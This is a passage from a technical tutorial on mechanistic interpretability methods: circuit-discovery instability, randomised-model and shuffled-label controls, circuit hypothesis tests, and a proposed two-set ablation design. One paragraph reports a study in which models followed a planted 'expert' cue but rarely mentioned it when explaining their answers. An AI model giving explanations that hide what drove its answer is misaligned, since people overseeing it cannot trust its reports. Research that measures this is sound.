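Conversely, a high correlation can hide instability. A model has thousands of connections with scores near zero, and a few very large scores can keep the correlation high while the medium-sized ones change completely. It helps to compare the gap at the cut-off with the noise floor. In run 1, the gap between C and D is 0.01, but scores move by up to 0.03 between runs, so we can't tell from the data which of the two belongs in the top three.

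Méloux and colleagues' results do not rule out a stable core of this kind. In a larger set of 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, found with many settings, only 464 of 32,491 possible connections appeared at all, and only a few appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits. The researchers acknowledge that their overlap measure treats all connections as equally important, and that a weighted measure might reveal such a core.

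### Varying the settings

Méloux and colleagues found that different settings can produce almost entirely different circuits. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on Greater-Than, two circuits found with EAP-IG had an overlap of only 0.086. One search summed the scores over prompts and replaced activations with their average, while the other took the median score and used activations from a corrupted prompt. When only the replacement activations differed, the overlap was 0.571, so much of the drop seems to come from using the median.

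The circuits also differed in size, with 28 connections in one and 10 in the other. Their overlap could have been at most 0.36, even if the larger circuit had contained every connection in the smaller one, but they shared only three connections. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 and 20 percent of prompts, so this measure gives almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

Changing the settings can also change what the method measures, as switching from mean to resample ablation does, so two different results can both be correct. Méloux and colleagues found that even the amount of noise used to corrupt a prompt affected which connections EAP-IG selected. If the jump in a trace is 0.60 with one baseline and 0.05 with another, repeating the measurements will not resolve the disagreement. The analyst can instead list a few reasonable settings in advance, compute the jump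 with each, and report the full range.

### Mixed prompt templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that a better scoring method can remove some of the instability, and that another part reflects real differences inside the model. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), changes one step of EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps and record the slope of the target $M$ at each. For one number $a$ in an activation, with value $a^k$ at step $k$, the scores are

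$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a^K - a^0)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\Big|_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\Big|_k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

EAP-IG gives every slope the same weight, while CEAP weights each slope by how far the activation moved during that step. Suppose the activation moves by 0.1 in the first step, where the slope is 5, and by 0.9 in the second, where the slope is 0. The target changes by 0.5, which is the value CEAP gives. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 1.0 by the average slope of 2.5 and gives 2.5. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by their actual effects, while EAP-IG can misrank them. The branches of a real transformer interact, so the proof suggests but does not guarantee that CEAP ranks them more accurately there.

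They tested both methods on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits. CEAP's overlap was equal to or higher than EAP-IG's, but its circuits did not consistently reproduce the model's behaviour better. These overlaps aren't comparable with the 0.56 from bootstrap resampling, because the models, sampling and circuit sizes all differ.

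To test how wording affects circuits, Wu and colleagues computed a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and grouped the prompts by template, a fixed sentence pattern with changeable words. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups.

In one case, the circuit found for "The senators like to watch television shows and" was applied to "The teachers the parent". For the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. With the first prompt's circuit, the wrong form's probability was 0.22 higher. The circuits found for the two prompts had an overlap of 0.13.

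Mixing such templates can make an average unstable even when every score is exact. Suppose half of 100 prompts rely on connection P and the other half on connection Q, each with an effect of 1, and all of them use connection R with an effect of 0.5. All three connections then average 0.5. If a resampled dataset contains 51 prompts of the first kind and 49 of the second, P, Q and R average 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50, so a circuit made of the top two connections contains P and R. With 49 and 51, it contains Q and R. These circuits share one of three connections, an overlap of one third, even though the model's computation on each prompt is the same. Analysing each template separately removes the problem.

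This can't fully explain Méloux and colleagues' results. Wu and colleagues' version of Greater-Than has only one template, and that task produced some of the lowest overlaps in the bootstrap test, 0.33 and 0.42 in the two Llama models. Small circuits and near-ties are more likely causes there.

The two papers also seem to conflict on paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues report a fairly high average overlap of 0.80, but Wu and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically. The results are compatible if averaging over many prompts blends several circuits into one that changes little when the wording changes. The blended circuit may be stable without describing how the model handles any particular sentence.

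Sentence patterns change throughout a generated text, so a trace can jump because the model uses a different circuit for the same task in a new clause. To estimate the noise floor around such a jump, the analyst should first change only the words within each pattern, such as the nouns and colours, and then change the pattern itself. If the scores stay stable when the words change but shift when the pattern changes, the pattern is a more likely cause than random error. Exact patching on each pattern can then test whether different components are involved.

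## Control experiments that separate a change of mechanism from measurement error

Repeating a measurement shows whether a jump is larger than random noise, but some methods produce the same false jump every time, which control experiments can expose. A negative control applies the method where the supposed mechanism is absent, so a similar jump there must have another cause. A positive control tests whether the method can detect a real change by applying it to a model whose mechanism researchers already know.

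### Randomised models

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon with MRI while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for neural networks. The analyst runs the complete method on null models, copies of the network that lack the mechanism in question, usually because random numbers have replaced the learned weights.

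Suppose the largest jump in the real trace is 0.60. The analyst computes the same statistic for $B$ null models and counts the number $k$ that match or exceed it. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

If 2 of 99 randomised models have a jump of at least 0.60, $p$ is 3/100, or 0.03. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real result as one of the draws, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen threshold. The smallest possible $p$ is 0.048 with 20 randomised models and 0.0099 with 100. An analyst who tested 200 positions separately at a threshold of 0.05, with the Bonferroni correction, would need at least 3,999 randomised models for any position to pass. Using the largest jump in each trace as the statistic removes the need for this correction, as it does with comparison texts.

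The null models should also produce scores similar in size to the trained model's. If random weights shrink every logit, a jump of 0.60 in the trained model will look exceptional for that reason alone. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) drew new values for each weight matrix from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance. On several measures, these randomised models resembled the trained model more than the untrained starting weights did.

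*The Dead Salmons* tests the approach on probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property from a model's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers.

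BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite these results. A random network also gives each word its own pattern of activity, so a probe can learn that "awful" appears in bad reviews. Comparing the trained network with a random one separates what the trained layers added from what was already available in the words.

Heap and colleagues found a similar problem with learned features. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to identify where the feature was active. In the largest Pythia model, these automated scores were about the same for trained and randomised weights, and were near chance only in a control where a word had a different random embedding each time it appeared. In smaller models, the randomised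 versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

A simpler measure, the range of tokens each feature responds to, did separate trained models from randomised ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to an increasingly wide range of tokens, while in randomised models they mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. Explanations of the randomised models' features could still score well because a label such as "responds to the word 'dog'" is easy to write and check. Clear labels on two features are therefore not evidence that a trace's jump between them reflects learned computation.

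### Stronger null models

Comparing the trained model with a random network is a weak test of whether the trained model changed mechanism. The random network can't write French, so almost anything the trained model has learned about French could make its trace at "noir" look different. A difference between the two therefore shows only that the jump depends on training. *The Dead Salmons* itself calls the comparison a low bar. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with brain recordings, describes its random-weight models as a matched reference. They show whether training improves predictions beyond what the architecture, the tokeniser and the fitted readout already provide.

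*The Dead Salmons* lists several narrower nulls. Each answers a different question about a jump.

| Null | What it removes | Meaning if the jump remains |
|---|---|---|
| New random weights in one block of layers | What that block learned | The jump doesn't depend on that learning |
| Random rotation of one layer's activations | The particular directions that carry information, but not lengths or angles | The method responds to general geometry |
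| Partly trained copy of the model | Abilities learned late in training | The jump depends on something learned earlier |
| Shuffled labels | The link between each text and the property under study | The fitting procedure produces the effect |

A shuffled-label control matters whenever the analyst fits something to data before intervening. In one example, from *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), multiple-choice questions included a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that represented the cue and tested whether changing that direction affected the explanation.

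In the strongest case, the direction predicted the cue with an $R^2$ of 0.95. In all three repeats, changing it had a larger effect than changing a random direction matched to the geometry of the activations, so the result passed that control. But in a second control, a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect with edits of about the same size, so only 24 to 39 percent of the effect could be due to the identity of the cue.

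Eftekharizadeh also measured the size of each edit, because directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes. In a fourth model, one result beat its control, but the edits differed in size, so the reason is unclear. When an intervention doesn't beat its control, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment has not established that the model causally uses the information, since the model may use it through an untested route.

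Different nulls can give different thresholds. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), a study of models trained on biological data, found that many signals that looked convincing under weak controls disappeared under stricter ones. Its strictest rule required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every null. If the 95th percentiles for the size of a jump were 0.15 with randomised weights, 0.30 with shuffled labels and 0.40 with comparison texts, the jump would have to exceed 0.40.

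### Matched components and features

Removing any ten attention heads will often damage a model's output, so a claim about particular heads needs a comparison with other heads. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how small Pythia models use context to distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word. It compared removing heads that seemed to do this with removing other heads from the same layer, whose attention to the helpful context words had not grown as the model improved at the task.

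Matching by layer isn't always enough, because one head in a layer may matter for nearly all text and another for almost none. Eftekharizadeh's standard requires components of the same kind, layer and general importance. One way to measure general importance is by how far the output distribution moves when a component is removed. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence for this when comparing how removing components affects two abilities, so that severe damage to the whole model isn't mistaken for damage to a specific ability.

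Features need a similar control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders while keeping some of the weights random or nearly random. These did almost as well as ordinary autoencoders on the usual tests.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
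| Finding known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison is somewhat less damaging than it looks. In one of the three partly random designs, each feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A feature direction can meet that limit and still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction, far more than two random directions normally have in a space of over 2,000 dimensions. This design lost only 6 percent in reconstruction and matched the trained autoencoders on explanations. The results still show that passing these tests isn't enough to validate a set of features.

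Random features can also test whether detecting a change depends on using trained features. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compared models before and after further training on example answers. The changes exceeded the normal variation between training runs, but a set of random directions, matched in number and sparsity, detected them as well as a trained autoencoder did. The change in activations was therefore real, but detecting it was not evidence for the trained features in particular. The paper tested only one random set, so the result may not hold for every set.

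If a trace of feature scores jumps, the analyst can compute the same trace with random features. If both traces jump, the cause is probably a broad shift in activations, which may come from something as routine as the start of a new clause.

### Random continuations

Other continuations of the same prompt can show whether a jump is specific to the text the model happened to write. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a model's written reasoning at a fixed fraction of its length and has the model write a new ending. The paper uses this procedure to find reliable answers, which tend to reappear, but it can also be applied to a trace. An analyst can cut the text several tokens before the jump, sample 99 new endings, and record the largest jump over the same number of tokens in each.

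If 60 of the 99 endings have a jump at least as large, $p$ is 0.61, and the original jump is ordinary for this prompt. The jump could still reflect a real change of mechanism, one that the model regularly makes at such points. But an explanation that relies on something unique to the original text is probably wrong.

The cut has to come before "est" for a fixed target's score to vary. The model predicts "noir" at the position of "est", so a new ending that starts after "est" can't change the score there.

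### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Controls can also test a complete circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) set out three strict criteria in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*.

Equivalence requires the circuit to perform the task as well as the full model. The test allows the circuit a 40 to 60 percent chance of doing better than the full model on a random prompt.

Independence means that the model's performance with the circuit removed is statistically unrelated to the full model's performance. This should hold if the circuit alone performs the task.

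A circuit is minimal if every connection in it matters. To judge whether a connection matters enough, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections, and record the change in the score. Repeating this shows how much the score changes when an irrelevant connection is removed. Removing a real connection should usually change the score more.

Researchers applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from artificial models whose weights had been computed from a known program. The other four came from trained models, but the models for the induction circuit (which continues repeated sequences) and the docstring circuit (which completes descriptions of computer code) were very small.

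| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Name task, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The original table's caption wrongly describes a tick as a rejected null hypothesis; the text makes clear that a tick means a pass.

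A circuit can also pass the first two tests because there is too little data, since the null hypothesis in both is that the circuit is good. Suppose a circuit beats the full model on 14 of 20 prompts. If its true rate were 60 percent, it would win on 14 or more prompts a quarter of the time, so the test wouldn't reject it. If it won on 140 of 200 prompts, which is also 70 percent, the test would clearly reject it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often a bad circuit passes the tests.

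They also propose two easier tests, which compare the circuit with random ones. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it imitates the full model better than at least 90 percent of random circuits do. The circuits for the name task and Greater-Than passed against random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. A circuit can therefore fail the strict tests and still be of some use. However, about half of the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of the name-task circuit were unnecessary.

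The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the remaining connections. But for the name task and Greater-Than, replacing the entire model's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen when the activations were replaced with zeros. One possible reason is that replacing everything gives the model's normal answer to the corrupted prompt, while replacing a part mixes activations from two prompts and can push the output further from the original.

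The strictness of a comparison with random circuits depends on how researchers build them. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for circuits that detect whether a sentence needs a living agent next, as in "The bridge was inspected by the". Their circuits reached 85 percent faithfulness in four models, while circuits of randomly chosen connections restored almost nothing. But randomly chosen connections rarely form a route from input to output, so such random circuits are likely to fail. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from complete routes, which makes a stricter comparison.

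The most useful comparison for a trace is to take the circuits found at two positions and test each one at the other position. If the circuit found at "est" explains the output at "noir" as well as the circuit found at "noir" does, the analyst has no evidence that the mechanism changed, even if the two lists of connections differ.

### Models with a known mechanism

If a method shows no change, it may be unable to detect one. To rule this out, an analyst needs to test the method on a case where the right answer is known.

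The two artificial circuits are positive controls of this kind. A program called Tracr turned a short procedure, such as reversing a list, into the weights of a transformer. If these circuits had failed the tests, the tests would have been suspect. They passed, but this is only modestly reassuring because such models are much tidier than trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues built a harder positive control. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a space of only 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others, and tested whether four kinds of autoencoder could recover the features. All four reconstructed the activations about equally well, accounting for about 71 percent of the variation. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43 percent. The reconstruction score alone would not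 have revealed that so many features were missing.

A researcher could test a trace by building a transformer that follows one rule up to a marker and another rule after it. The trace should change at the marker, but not in a second model that uses one rule throughout. Nearly any method should pass this test, so a failure would be more informative than a pass.

A more realistic check creates a small change in the model under study. The analyst chooses two neighbouring tokens where the trace is flat and halves the output of one attention head at the second token. If the head normally contributes 0.8 to the target, its score should fall to about 0.4. If the trace doesn't show this drop, the method can't rule out a natural change of the same size. Repeating the check with changes of several sizes gives the smallest change the method can reliably detect.

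### Removing two sets of components

The controls above can rule out particular errors, but a claim that the mechanism changed also needs positive evidence. The proposed design below combines several of these controls. It identifies the components that matter before the jump and those that matter after it, then removes both sets at both positions.

Suppose a model translates two English sentences as *Le chien est noir. Il est noir*, and the attribution score for "black" in the prompt is much lower for the second "noir" than for the first. The analyst suspects that some attention heads retrieve the colour from the English text for the first "noir", and that different heads copy it from the French text for the second. The attribution target at both positions is the logit of "noir" minus the logit of "blanc".

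1. The analyst collects 200 texts of this form, with different nouns and colours, and splits them at random into two halves. In each text, the target is the correct colour minus one fixed alternative.
2. On the first half, the analyst ranks the heads by their effect at each position. Set A contains heads that rank in the top ten before the jump but not after it. Set B contains heads that rank in the top ten after it but not before.
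3. On the second half, the analyst removes all of A at the first position and measures how far the target falls, then does the same at the second position. Set B gets the same treatment. The replacement activations come from parallel texts about other colours, and each removal affects only one position.

A head that attends to a different word at each position but is equally important at both appears in both rankings, so it belongs to neither set. A change in which word a head attends to therefore does not count, by itself, as a change of mechanism.

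With $E$ for the fall in the target, the main result is the interaction:

$$I = (E_{A,\text{before}} - E_{A,\text{after}}) + (E_{B,\text{after}} - E_{B,\text{before}})$$

The numbers below are invented. The standard error of the interaction is 0.2 in each case, assuming the interaction has a standard deviation of 2.0 across the 100 texts in the second half.

| Case | A before | A after | B before | B after | Interaction |
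|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects cross over | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Only A changes | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Neither changes | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

In the first case, the output depended on A before the jump and on B after it. The interaction is more than 16 times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. In the third case, the interaction is no larger than its standard error, so the original jump probably came from the attribution method or the selection of heads.

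The second case is misleading because its interaction is also far too large for chance, at more than eight standard errors, but nothing has taken over from A. A may contribute as much as before, with self-repair now hiding the effect of its removal. The target may also have saturated, so that it responds less to any change. If every removal had only 15 percent of its usual effect at the second position, the effect of removing A would fall from 2.0 to 0.3, and the effect of removing B from 0.2 to 0.03. With errors of this size, the drop for B is hard to distinguish from no change.

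The interaction must therefore include a crossover, where A matters more than B before the jump and less after it. A general loss of sensitivity would multiply both effects by the same factor, so it couldn't reverse their order. *Reading Without a Reader* shows the danger of relying on a single index. It withdrew one of its measures of how differently removals affected the two abilities because the data didn't determine that measure's scale.

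#### Why the texts need two halves

Choosing heads and testing them on the same texts can produce a false crossover. Suppose all 512 heads in a model have a true effect of 0.02 at both positions, but the choice of texts adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each measurement. The top ten heads at the first position will then have an average measured effect of about 0.14, because the analyst selected heads with large positive errors. Their errors at the second position are unrelated to those at the first, so their average measured effect there will be about 0.02.

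If the effects are additive, set A seems to fall from 1.4 to 0.2 and set B seems to rise from 0.2 to 1.4. No head changed, yet the interaction of 2.4 looks decisive. On the second half of the texts, both sets would have an effect of about 0.2 at both positions. Punzo and colleagues split their data similarly, using 500 examples to find each circuit and the rest to evaluate it.

As a further check, the analyst can shuffle the labels by tossing a coin for each text in the first half to decide whether to swap its "before" and "after" scores. The analyst then selects two sets by the usual rule and tests them on the second half. Doing this 99 times shows how large an interaction the procedure produces when the labels carry no information. If none of the 99 interactions reaches 3.3, $p$ is 0.01.

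#### Hidden compensation and overlapping mechanisms

Even a crossover could arise from self-repair, if B can compensate for the removal of A before the jump and A can compensate for the removal of B after it. Removing both sets together tests for this. If their effects add up, joint removal should lower the target by about 2.2 before the jump and 2.1 after it. If it lowers the target by 4.0 at both positions, B could already replace much of A's contribution before the jump, and A could still replace much of B's afterwards. Both sets may therefore have been available throughout, even though the model's dependence on them changed.

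The closest published experiment compares tasks instead of positions in a text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meanings, and removes each group while models complete vocabulary lists. In Llama 2 7B, removing the token-copying heads left performance on synonyms intact, as the theory predicts. In OLMo 2 7B, removing the meaning-copying heads also impaired the copying of nonsense words. In Pythia 6.9B, removing the token-copying heads also impaired performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. The paper gives no firm explanation, but suggests that the two mechanisms may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on much less data.

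The proposed design would also be weaker if the same heads both translated and copied. Those heads would appear in both rankings, so the analyst would find no crossover even if the model had started to use them differently. A crossover can support a claim that different components took over, but its absence doesn't show that the mechanism stayed the same.

A crossover also doesn't show why the mechanism changed. In the example, the first French "noir" gives the model something new to copy. Replacing it with "grand" (big) in a replay tests whether it caused the change. If A regains its effect at the second position, the new input caused the mechanism to change.

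### When two circuits count as the same mechanism

Comparing two circuits by their lists of components can make one mechanism look like two, or two mechanisms look like one. *The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example of the first error. Two redundant components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Either component alone reproduces every output when the other is set to zero, so one circuit can list only A and another only B, though the mechanism is the same.

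A search at "est" could therefore return A, and a search at "noir" could return B. The Jaccard overlap between these circuits would be zero, although the model did the same thing at both tokens. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since the two are equally small, but further interventions do. If the input is 1 and the analyst sets A to 0, the full model still outputs 1 because of B, while the circuit containing only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the result of every such intervention. Where several circuits remain equally good, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

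High overlap between two circuits can also mislead, by suggesting a shared mechanism where there may be none. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of heads whose removal made a model's answers resemble the speech of people with a language disorder. It searched separately on two tasks, one involving the story of Cinderella and the other a sandwich. The two sets for the same disorder often shared more heads than chance would predict. But in all seven pairs with shared heads, removing only those heads did not produce the impairment on either task. If two circuits share half their heads, an analyst should test what the shared heads do without the rest.

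The model's output is also an unreliable guide to whether its mechanism changed. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions and found that attribution patterns could differ considerably between answers with similar meanings and be similar between answers with different meanings. Some of the difference may come from wording, because each pattern was an average over the tokens of one answer. The average for "He was born in Paris" also covers the words "He was born in", so it could differ from the average for "Paris" even if the model retrieved the city in the same way.

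Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare mechanisms without first describing them. They treat two models as equivalent if every implementation of one model's algorithm also implements the other's. To approximate this, they create variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task, then check whether a variant's internal representations are closer to those of another variant of the same model than to those of the other model.

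If both models use the same algorithm, the variant of the same model should be closer only about half the time. If they use different algorithms, it should nearly always be closer. With $r$ for this proportion, and assuming it is the same for both models, their score is

$$1 - |2r - 1|$$

which is 1 when $r$ is 0.5, 0.2 when $r$ is 0.9, and 0 when $r$ is 1.

The positive control used a task with six known solutions. The models had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 once. Four solutions sorted the list and two counted its elements, and each had 100 variants. Pairs of models with the same solution scored high. Pairs with different sorting methods averaged 0.43, while pairs that combined a sorting method with a counting method averaged 0.01. On the name task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the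 two, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

Another experiment comes closer to tracing how a model generates text, because it compared different kinds of token within GPT-2. Sun and Toneva measured how much predicting each kind resembled a separate task, naming parts of speech. The average score for all tokens was 0.48. Closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation scored significantly higher, while articles and prepositions did not differ from the average. An analyst could use the same score to compare two positions in a set of similar texts, but would need ordinary pairs of positions as a reference, since even unselected tokens scored well above zero. The method needs many texts, so it can't show what happened in a single one.

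The 0.43 for different sorting methods illustrates that the analyst has to choose what counts as the same mechanism, a choice that can't be settled by experiment. Two of these methods are the same mechanism if the question is whether the model sorts, but different mechanisms if the question is how it sorts. Similarly, if one head copies "noir" at one token and another head copies it in the same way at the next, the model is using the same algorithm with different components.

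Researchers can disagree when they leave such choices unstated. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare directly. Before testing a trace, the analyst should decide whether a change of components counts as a change of mechanism or whether the operation itself has to change. The two-set removal tests only for a change of components.

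### Matching a jump to a test

A positive result in one row doesn't rule out the others. The tests near the top take little extra work, and the last needs many similar texts.

| Explanation of the jump | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The target changed | Follow one logit difference at both positions | The jump disappears |
| Rescaling or an attention sink | Compare raw totals and the ratio of two words' scores | The ratio stays flat |
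| A threshold removed a node | Compare the scores before pruning | The scores differ only slightly |
| Random or rounding error | Repeat with new seeds and in FP32 | The jump varies by about its own size |
| The analyst's settings | Repeat with several baselines or replacements chosen in advance | The jump appears with only some of them |
| The search covered many positions | Record the largest jump in comparison texts | Equally large jumps are common |
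| The input changed | Replace the newest tokens in a replay | The earlier scores return |
| The gradient saturated | Patch the component exactly at both positions | The exact effects are similar |
| Self-repair changed | Plot direct and total effects, and remove backups together | The direct effect stays flat |
| Architecture or word identity | Run the method on randomised models | They produce similar jumps |
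| Different components took over | Remove sets A and B at both positions in held-out texts | The effects cross over and exceed those of shuffled sets |
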